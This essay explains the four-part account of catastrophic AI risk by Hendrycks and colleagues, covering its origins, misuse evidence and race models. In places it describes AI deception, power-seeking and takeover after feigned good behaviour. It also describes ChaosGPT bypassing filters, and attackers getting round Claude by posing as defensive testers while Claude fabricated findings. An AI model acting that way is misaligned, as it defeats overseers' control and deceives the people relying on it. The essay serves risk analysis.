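# The four-part account of catastrophic AI risk: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs

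## What are the four categories, and where did the division come from?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023, hereafter the *Overview*), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, surveys the ways artificial intelligence could cause disaster on a very large scale. It sorts them into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. All three authors list their affiliation as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. In May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and the *Overview* followed in June. The authors revised it later that year, and the revised text cites a video from September.

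Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" for a wide audience, although most of their work is for empirical AI researchers. In the first footnote, they give this as the reason for the paper's imagery, stories and simplified style. Much had been written on the subject by 2023, but they thought it was scattered across papers that were for specialists or covered one risk at a time. The Center for AI Safety also published a condensed version on its website, along with an audio narration of the full paper.

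Hendrycks and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean the possibility of an event that devastates vast numbers of people. An existential risk is the possibility of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. This includes extinction, but also a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian government that could never be removed, even if everyone survived under it.

The distinction matters because it changes how much risk anybody could accept. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote risk as a notional product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. A chemical plant can reduce the first three by using safer chemicals, standing further from a town and giving its workers protective clothing. If people lose control of a strong AI system, the ability to cope may be zero. The same paper measures reliability in nines. A process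 that succeeds with probability $p$ has $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Some number of nines is enough for most hazards, but Hendrycks and Mazeika think each further nine is worth having when a failure would be permanent, since it cuts the chance of failure tenfold and nobody gets a second try. The Overview suggests in an appendix that a negligible existential risk might be one under 0.001% per century, which works out at five nines.

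### The four categories

Malicious use covers people who deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. A clear example is a terrorist group that uses an AI system to help design a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also include governments and companies that use AI for surveillance, censorship or propaganda to entrench their own power.

An AI race is competition between states or between companies that pushes them to deploy unsafe AI or hand control over to it. This can end badly even if no competitor wants it to. For example, a military that automates its retaliation because it expects its rival to do the same is acting sensibly from its own point of view, but the danger comes from both sides doing it.

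Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build and run them. For example, a model might leak or be stolen, an engineer might introduce a bug that nobody catches, or managers might dismiss a warning from their own staff. The Overview ties such accidents to a weak safety culture, in which people treat safety as a constraint on their work rather than as one of its aims. On its website, the Center for AI Safety instead says the accidents are most likely in organizations that "prioritize profits over safety", a phrase that appears under the AI race in the full paper. This may be a small slip, but the two categories are evidently closely related.

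Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot control. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the only one of the four risks unique to AI, since criminals, rivalries and badly run organizations are also problems for other dangerous technologies. They also consider it more technical than the other three and admit that the mechanisms they propose for it are more speculative.

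### Yampolskiy's grid

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* assigns each category a type of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for an AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs. Its conclusion calls these "proximate causes", meaning the causes closest to the harm. The only source it cites for the scheme is *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short workshop paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He had posted a version of it in November 2015 as *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*.

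Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by their cause and by whether the danger enters before or after deployment. The cause can be external (a deliberate act, a mistake or something in the system's surroundings) or internal, by which he meant that the system modified itself. These four causes and two stages make eight cells, which he lettered a to h. He thought the route favoured by films and novels, in which the machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely. The last row below is an addition showing the category in the Overview with the corresponding type of cause.

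| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) Military robots and cyber weapons; malware; sabotage by an insider; deliberately unsafe training data | (c) Bugs; badly weighted objectives; goals misaligned with human values; a design that resists correction | (e) A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from extraterrestrials | (g) A "seed" AI that improves itself and acquires goals of its own |
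| After deployment | (b) Hacking; orders to do something illegal; activists who help an unsafe AI out of its laboratory | (d) Undetected flaws; misheard or ill-considered commands; grabs for computing resources | (f) A cosmic ray or manufacturing defect that flips a single bit in the hardware | (h) A superhuman AI that strips out its safeguards, or behaves well for years before it takes over |
| Category in the Overview | Malicious use | Organizational risks | AI race | Rogue AIs |

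*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, uses the grid as the starting point for its causal taxonomy because it was simple and comprehensive, and because the paper it came from was the fifth most cited of those the repository had found. For example, a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain goes in cell b (on purpose, after deployment).

The Overview keeps Yampolskiy's column headings much more closely than their contents. His environment column contains oddities such as the alien signal and the flipped bit. When he restated the scheme in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he described that column as miscellaneous cases to do with a system's surroundings. It doesn't include rivalry between companies or armies. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the label to "environmental/structural" and used it for competitive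 pressure. The race category therefore takes very little from Yampolskiy beyond a name for its type of cause.

The Overview moves most of Yampolskiy's column for mistakes to rogue AIs. He had put misaligned goals in that column, along with systems that protect themselves from shutdown or seize resources, because they result from a designer's error. The move makes "internal" a broader category than it was for Yampolskiy, who meant self-modification. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system can go rogue simply because its developers trained it on a flawed objective. That leaves the organization around the system under "accidental", a subject Yampolskiy hardly discusses.

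Weapons also changed category. Yampolskiy counted military robots and drones as AI made dangerous on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons in the chapter on the AI race, because they expect competition to push militaries into building them.

Both papers classify a fault by how it came about, so the same faulty line of code could fall into different categories. Yampolskiy imagined a hacker who reverses a sign in an AI's objective, making a system for curing cancer try to maximize the number of cancer cases. He filed that under "on purpose". The Overview describes a real case in which researchers at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward by mistake during a code cleanup, and the model they were training produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. It classifies this as an organizational accident.

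Hendrycks and colleagues do not keep Yampolskiy's division by timing. They give no reason, but he had already conceded that dangerous properties can enter at both stages, and that the line between the stages is very blurry for a self-improving AI. Yampolskiy thought an AI that somebody deliberately makes malevolent is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, while Hendrycks and colleagues put racing first. If an existential catastrophe happens, they think the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to stop the competition.

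### The hazard list of 2022

The authors' own earlier work is a better guide to where the hazards themselves came from. Hendrycks and Mazeika posted *X-Risk Analysis* in June 2022, a year before the Overview, and the first person they thanked in it was Thomas Woodside, who later co-wrote the Overview. They wrote it to help AI researchers work out how a piece of research bears on existential risk. It lists eight "speculative hazards and failure modes", all of which reappear in the Overview.

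| Hazard in 2022 | What it meant | Where it landed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | AI for aerial combat, cyberattacks, chemical weapons or control of nuclear silos | Split between malicious use (biological and chemical weapons) and AI race (autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, automated retaliation) |
| Enfeeblement | People lose know-how and self-government as machines take over important functions | AI race, under the automated economy |
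| Eroded epistemics | Personalized disinformation and persuasive AI damage collective judgement | Malicious use, under persuasive AIs |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value | Rogue AIs, under the new name of proxy gaming |
| Value lock-in | The values of one powerful group become permanent | Malicious use, under concentration of power |
| Emergent functionality | Capabilities or goals appear that nobody designed | Split between organizational risks (unforeseen capabilities) and rogue AIs (goal drift) |
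| Deception | A system wins approval by misleading people, or behaves differently when they are watching | Rogue AIs |
| Power-seeking behavior | A system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal | Rogue AIs |

The Overview does not include a key of this kind, but its borrowings are easy to trace because it reuses examples along with the hazards: the film *WALL-E* for enfeeblement, Volkswagen's emissions cheating for deception, and, in the pages on power-seeking, Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. It also corrects at least one example. In their 2022 appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika credited the discovery of new chemical weapons to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. The Overview correctly attributes it to a drug-design system that researchers had altered to reward toxicity.

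The Overview includes hazards with no counterpart on the list, such as the deliberate release of AI agents to act on their own and natural selection among AI systems. Hendrycks had worked out the latter idea in a separate paper the same year.

The eight hazards are also unevenly divided among the four categories. Three of them and part of a fourth fall under rogue AIs, while organizational risks include only half of one, the part about being surprised by what a new model can do. A survey based on these eight hazards alone would probably have had two long chapters, on misuse and on loss of control, and a shorter one on competition.

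The rest came from a different part of the 2022 paper, where Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow from safety engineering to sort AI risks by scope. Some risks concern whether a single system operates safely. Operational risks concern whether an organization can run the system safely, and their examples are alarm fatigue (operators stop reacting to warnings because there are so many), theft of the model, a lack of safety culture, and competitive pressures that undervalue safety. The widest scope is institutional and societal, and includes an AI arms race. The last two groups resemble the 2023 categories of organizational risks and AI race, and the only item that moved between them was competitive pressure inside companies, which was grouped with the arms race in 2023.

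In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika count culture and competition as sources of risk because they reject the idea that accidents have a root cause. Older methods of accident analysis assume a chain of events leading from one trigger to the failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that complex systems contain feedback loops and several causes at once, so working backwards along a chain misses much of what mattered. They think it is more fruitful to ask how various factors contributed, including the safety team's resources, the behavior that a field rewards, the cost of adding safety features, and pressure to be productive or to beat a competitor. On this view, improving any of these factors reduces risk, even if nobody can identify an accident that was prevented. Both papers include a diagram of such influences adapted from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

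("Proximate" is a strange word for causes of this sort, which do their work at some distance from the harm.)

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) arranges the same material differently. It covers misuse, misalignment and systemic risks first, then groups race dynamics and accidents in a separate section with indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. The four-part account puts racing and organizational accidents on the same level as misuse and rogue AI, a choice that Yampolskiy's grid did not require.

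### How the chapters are built

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the four categories a chapter on its particular hazards. They usually start with something small or something that has already happened, and argue that it could grow. The chapter on malicious use opens with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people. The one on organizational risks opens with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the one on rogue AIs with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began writing hateful tweets within a day of its release in 2016.

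Next, each chapter has a short fictional story in which some of the hazards lead to disaster. The race chapter has two, one about armies and one about the economy. The bioterrorism story is deliberately vague, to reduce the risk of inspiring anyone. After the story, each chapter gives practical suggestions and ends with a paragraph headed "Positive Vision", which describes a world where the risk is under control.

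*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists possible catastrophes rather than forecasting them. It says that some are more likely than others and that some rule each other out. It follows the risk-management practice of asking what could go wrong before it does, and for that purpose a long list is more useful than a well-calibrated one.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* divides the subject to identify "risk sources that warrant intervention", and the suggestions in each chapter require different people to act. There are four suggestions against malicious use, including limits on access to dangerous models and legal liability for developers. The six against racing mostly need a regulator or several governments at once, and the most ambitious is public control of general-purpose AI, with the physics laboratory CERN as a model for a joint project. An AI company could adopt most of the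 ten suggestions in the chapter on organizations on its own, such as appointing a chief risk officer, paying outsiders to attack its systems, and putting at least 30% of its research scientists on safety. The four suggestions for rogue AIs include support for technical research in several fields, such as methods for finding hidden functions inside a model.

Past work on existential risk concentrated on what Hendrycks and colleagues call targeted interventions, such as technical research on AI control. They wanted to add broad ones, including changes to laws, treaties and the way companies run themselves. A scheme that covered only misuse and loss of control would have defeated that purpose, because their sixteen suggestions about racing and organizations would have had no obvious place in it.

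## Why is malicious use a category of its own, and what does it include?

An AI system that did exactly what its user asked, with no bugs and no goals of its own, would still be dangerous if the user wanted to kill people. It might be more dangerous than a buggy one, because terrorists, like other users, get more out of a reliable system. Malicious use therefore needs its own remedies, which mostly concern who can access a system and what they can do with it.

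### The least cautious holder decides

Hendrycks and colleagues justify the category by arguing that when many people have a dangerous capability, it takes only one of them to use it, so the good sense of the others offers little protection. That person doesn't have to be malicious. In their example, a research team wants to publish an AI system with biological skills because it would speed up medicine. Other teams may think this too risky, but they can't veto it, so the least risk-averse team decides for everyone. If somebody then builds a weapon with the system, it is too late to withdraw it.

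Suppose ten teams could each release such a system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that releasing it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A majority vote among the same ten teams would almost never reach the wrong conclusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and small groups from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power. Of the four hazards in the chapter, bioterrorism and the deliberate release of AI agents are mainly bottom-up, concentration of power is top-down, and persuasion can be either.

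### Bioterrorism

An engineered pathogen could spread faster than governments can respond. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. More people are also becoming able to make an engineered pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new ones. The price of gene synthesis (making DNA to order) halves about every 15 months, and they expect AI assistants to supply expertise that most people lack. They conclude that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could cause one.

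A simple model is enough to test this. If each of $N$ capable people has the same independent chance $p$ of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Nobody knows $p$. The table uses an invented value of one in a million a year for the original 30,000.

| Capable people | How likely the newcomers are to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
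|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | No newcomers | 3% |
| 3 million | As likely as the original 30,000 | 95% |
| 3 million | A tenth as likely | 28% |
| 3 million | A hundredth as likely | 6% |

The claim holds, though strictly speaking the expected number of attacks is proportional to $N$, rather than the probability of at least one. The expected number rises a hundredfold here, from 0.03 to 3 a year, while the probability rises about 32-fold because it can't go above 100%.

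The assumption that newcomers are as likely to attack as trained biologists matters much more, as the last two rows show, and it could be wrong in either direction. Newcomers might be more likely to attack if they have no career to lose and no colleagues who might notice something. But most people who gain a capability only because they have a chatbot will never take any interest in it. The model also treats attackers as independent, although they may work in groups or copy one another.

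The model's most important assumption is that AI help is enough to make an ordinary person capable. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or instruction, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was benign.

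The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The LLM group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed significance. The LLM group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

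This result is statistically weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Using a model fitted afterwards to the pooled tasks, they estimated that LLM access multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial was about novices, so its results fit the formula above only loosely. But if the pool of capable people grew 2.35-fold, the top of that range, instead of a hundredfold, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 3% to about 7%.

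So a hundredfold increase looks implausible for the models of mid-2025, but the reason is less clear. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching. But SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. If incorrect advice is the explanation, the result is less reassuring, because newer models may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

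Developers have since become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, explains that a model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also lacks CB-2 capabilities. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026.

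OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology version of its main model GPT-6 Astra, as "High" in biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this rating. The model scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, just under OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. Its score exceeded the threshold, at 85.0%, only when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide.

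These ratings don't contradict the trial, because they are precautionary and rest partly on written questions. But the trial is a reason to doubt that a high score means a novice could do the work. An AI system that ran laboratory equipment itself might remove the need for a skilled person. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of this ability, in which OpenAI's model had to carry out a workflow on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

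Malicious users can also be difficult to recognize, because the category depends on intent, which is often hard to observe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Several had links to state programs, and people in all five cases bypassed the company's regional restrictions. But Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the researchers may not know which one their sponsors want.

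### Cyberattacks

Hendrycks and colleagues give cyberattacks no section in the chapter on malicious use, and they cover cyberwarfare between states in the chapter on the AI race. This omission now looks odd, because the best evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for serious crime comes from hacking. A hacker needs no cell cultures or special materials, so AI can help with much more of the work than it can for someone making a biological weapon.

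Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

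A state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people for all this. The campaign is therefore evidence that AI saves labor for attackers who were already capable, but it provides little evidence about new ones. Evidence about newcomers came in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One activist with stolen access keys and various financially motivated attackers each ran campaigns against several victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse also found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrated AI, and no longer in their technical skill.

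All of this comes from one company's view of its own product, with no control group like the one in the laboratory trial. Infobae reports that OpenAI treats both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, which is at least consistent with that view.

### Agents released on purpose

An AI agent acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, so somebody can give it a terrible goal. In 2023, one month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project did this more or less as a stunt. The project bypassed the model's safety filters, turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity", among other things. ChaosGPT gathered some research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

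The espionage campaign shows that at least one of those limits has moved, although people directed that operation. The limit seems to hold in biology. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people might release a dangerous agent because they want to cause harm, believe that a chatbot they love deserves freedom, or think AI ought to replace humanity. On the last point, they quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. But holding that opinion is very different from releasing a destructive agent. Their figure that around 3% of people are sociopaths or psychopaths is also weak evidence, because it doesn't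 show how many would want to release one. Still, the argument about the least cautious holder requires only a few such people, provided the agents are capable enough.

### Persuasion

AI could produce personalized disinformation for millions of people at once, and chatbots could exploit the trust of people who regard them as friends. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that if anyone could do this, the public would face so many lies that it would rely on a few sources it trusted. If only a few people could do it, they would control the popular narrative. In both cases, a small number of people would decide what everyone else believes.

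There is now strong evidence that AI is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers increased donations by less than 7 pence.

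The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54, and it replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

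This mechanism differs from the one in the 2023 account, which stressed personalization and emotional bonds. The evidence on personalization is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which tailoring a message to the reader's psychology made it significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' influence had disappeared by then. The extra generosity was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were volunteers in an online study who typically talked for about 14 minutes. A propagandist would have to get people's attention first and then reach them repeatedly, so access to an audience may matter as much as skill at persuasion.

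### Concentration of power

Dictators have always needed officials to watch the population and soldiers to obey, and their regimes often become vulnerable when they die. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could remove these weaknesses. A small group could monitor everyone without millions of willing officials, enforce its rule with autonomous weapons, and leave much of the government to systems that do not die. Companies might use AI to manipulate customers and drown out citizens in politics. Even rulers with good intentions could do permanent damage by locking in today's values, just as many people in the 1960s would have seen nothing wrong with locking in theirs.

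There is already evidence that states want AI for repression. Anthropic lists state propaganda institutions and commercial spyware vendors among the users it shut down in the eight months to August 2026, and its cases include surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Concentration of power counts as an existential risk because AI might make a regime permanent. These cases don't show whether it would, and it's hard to see what evidence could settle that in advance.

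Hackenburg and colleagues point to a less obvious way AI could concentrate power in the companies that supply it. If every political campaign could use the same persuasive AI, none would gain an advantage over the others, but the suppliers could still decide which positions it would argue for.

### Who should have access?

Restricting powerful AI to a small group and monitoring how people use it makes bottom-up misuse harder, but also gives that group the tools for top-down misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and call for balancing the two risks.

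Their first remedy is biosecurity. Part of it, such as testing wastewater for pathogens and improving protective equipment, has nothing to do with AI. This part avoids the dilemma almost entirely, because it protects people from both natural and engineered diseases without anyone having to control AI. They also suggest removing dangerous biological knowledge from general-purpose models. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more.

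The second remedy is to offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services, and only to customers whose identity the company has checked. GPT-Rosalind-6 works this way. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, but it refused 9.4% of the questions in the biological risk test, while Astra refused 29.2%. Infobae reports that organizations must show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. Anthropic came to favor such programs because its filters could not distinguish drugs from poisons in the hardest cases.

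Restriction also makes models less useful to ordinary users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures how many hazardous biology questions a model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions until early November 2026, when the figure rose to 57%.

The third remedy Hendrycks and colleagues propose is research on detection methods that catch misuse even when people try to evade them. The fourth is legal liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it was careless, which gives it a reason to prevent misuse and to buy insurance. This should work tolerably well for fraud or hacking, but less well for a pandemic, because the damage would exceed what a company or its insurer could pay.

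People disagree most sharply about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of an open model cannot check who uses it, cut off abusers or recall it. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing its weights. The main objection is that this would leave the most powerful systems to a few companies and governments, and that top-down misuse begins with this kind of concentration.

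Hendrycks and colleagues answer this only in part. They say the rule should not let developers withhold useful and harmless information, such as what outsiders need to know about training data to check a model for bias. Ideally, a democratically accountable body would control any system too dangerous to release, with strong checks and no more surveillance than necessary. Another argument for caution is that it is easier to undo, because a developer can always release a model later. That argument works if restrictions are temporary, but it fails if they let someone seize power permanently, a possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously. Their reply would be stronger if the chapter explained how to create an accountable body, but none of its four remedies would restrain a government.

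The argument about the least cautious holder also applies to developers, because a restriction protects the public only as far as the most permissive supplier of a comparable model allows. In one of the biological cases, Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists used a competitor's model for the requests that Claude would refuse, and later used other, more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

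## Why is racing counted as a source of risk?

A company whose model refuses dangerous requests can lose customers to one whose model answers them. Hendrycks and colleagues count such competition as a separate source of risk because individually sensible choices can together lead to a result nobody wanted.

Their main example is a military leader who thinks that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and so perhaps of human extinction. The leader also thinks that holding back would mean a 99% chance of losing a war. Let $E$ be how bad the leader thinks extinction would be, and $D$ how bad defeat would be. Ignoring all other losses, the leader does better by going ahead whenever

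$$0.10E < 0.99D, \quad\text{that is,}\quad E < 9.9D.$$

A leader who thinks extinction is nine times as bad as defeat should therefore take the gamble. Most people would presumably consider extinction much worse than that, since it would kill everyone on both sides and rule out all later generations. But people at war often see it as a struggle for survival, and if they expect defeat to destroy them, it can seem about as bad as extinction. A 10% risk isn't absurd either. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

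The inequality assumes that going ahead removes any chance of defeat, which overstates the benefit if the rival can go ahead too. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, each with a 50% chance of defeat if they make the same choice. If only one automates its weapons, its chance of defeat is 1% and the other's is 99%. Each country that automates adds an independent 10% chance of extinction, and both leaders think extinction is three times as bad as defeat. The table gives each side's expected loss, counting certain defeat as 1. All of these numbers except the 10% and the 99% are invented.

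| | Country B holds back | Country B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A loses 0.50, B loses 0.50 | A loses 1.19, B loses 0.31 |
| **Country A automates** | A loses 0.31, B loses 1.19 | A loses 0.98, B loses 0.98 |

Countries A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses less by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate, and each expects to lose almost twice as much as if both had held back. The chance of extinction rises from zero to 19%, and neither country gains an advantage.

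The trap disappears if the leaders take extinction seriously enough. With these numbers, a leader who thinks extinction is more than 5.4 times as bad as defeat does better by holding back, even if the rival automates. If both leaders think it is between about 4.9 and 5.4 times as bad, each would hold back if they could be sure that the other would too. So there are at least two ways to escape the trap, which are convincing leaders of the danger and giving them good reason to trust each other's restraint.

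### How competitors trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses its own safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

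Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e=0$ the teams don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

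$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu=2$ and maximum enmity, two teams are completely safe, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams disliked each other half as much, the chance would fall to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Putting $\mu=2$ and $e=1$ into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

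| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everybody knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with almost no margin takes almost no precautions.

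Neither result holds in every case. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capabilities are private, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=6$, for example, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

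The result about information is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be open about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder. They are more confident about reducing enmity and merging teams, which resembles the joint international project that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Regulation would instead set a minimum for $s$ that no team could gain from going below.

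The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety work always slows development. Some safety work also makes a product better, because customers want a system that does what they ask. The model applies best to precautions that customers can't see or don't care about, such as months of extra testing for a risk that would mostly fall on other people.

### Armies

Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person directing them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think these weapons are necessarily catastrophic in themselves, but expect them to make wars easier to start. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount, and a government that sends machines instead of soldiers avoids much of this pressure. Remote-controlled drones offer the same advantage, but they need operators and an enemy can jam their signals, which limits how many an army can use.

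Militaries had begun to move in this direction before the Overview came out. A drone probably attacked retreating forces in Libya without human oversight in March 2020, and Israel used an AI-guided drone swarm in combat in May 2021. An AI system also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020.

Speed then makes further automation hard to resist. If one army's systems can assess a battlefield and act faster than people can follow, an opponent that waits for human judgment will fall behind. Automatic retaliation is the most dangerous form of automation, because a false alarm on one side can set off a real attack, and the other side's systems will respond. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off stock values in minutes. The market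 soon recovered, but a flash war would cause irreversible loss of life.

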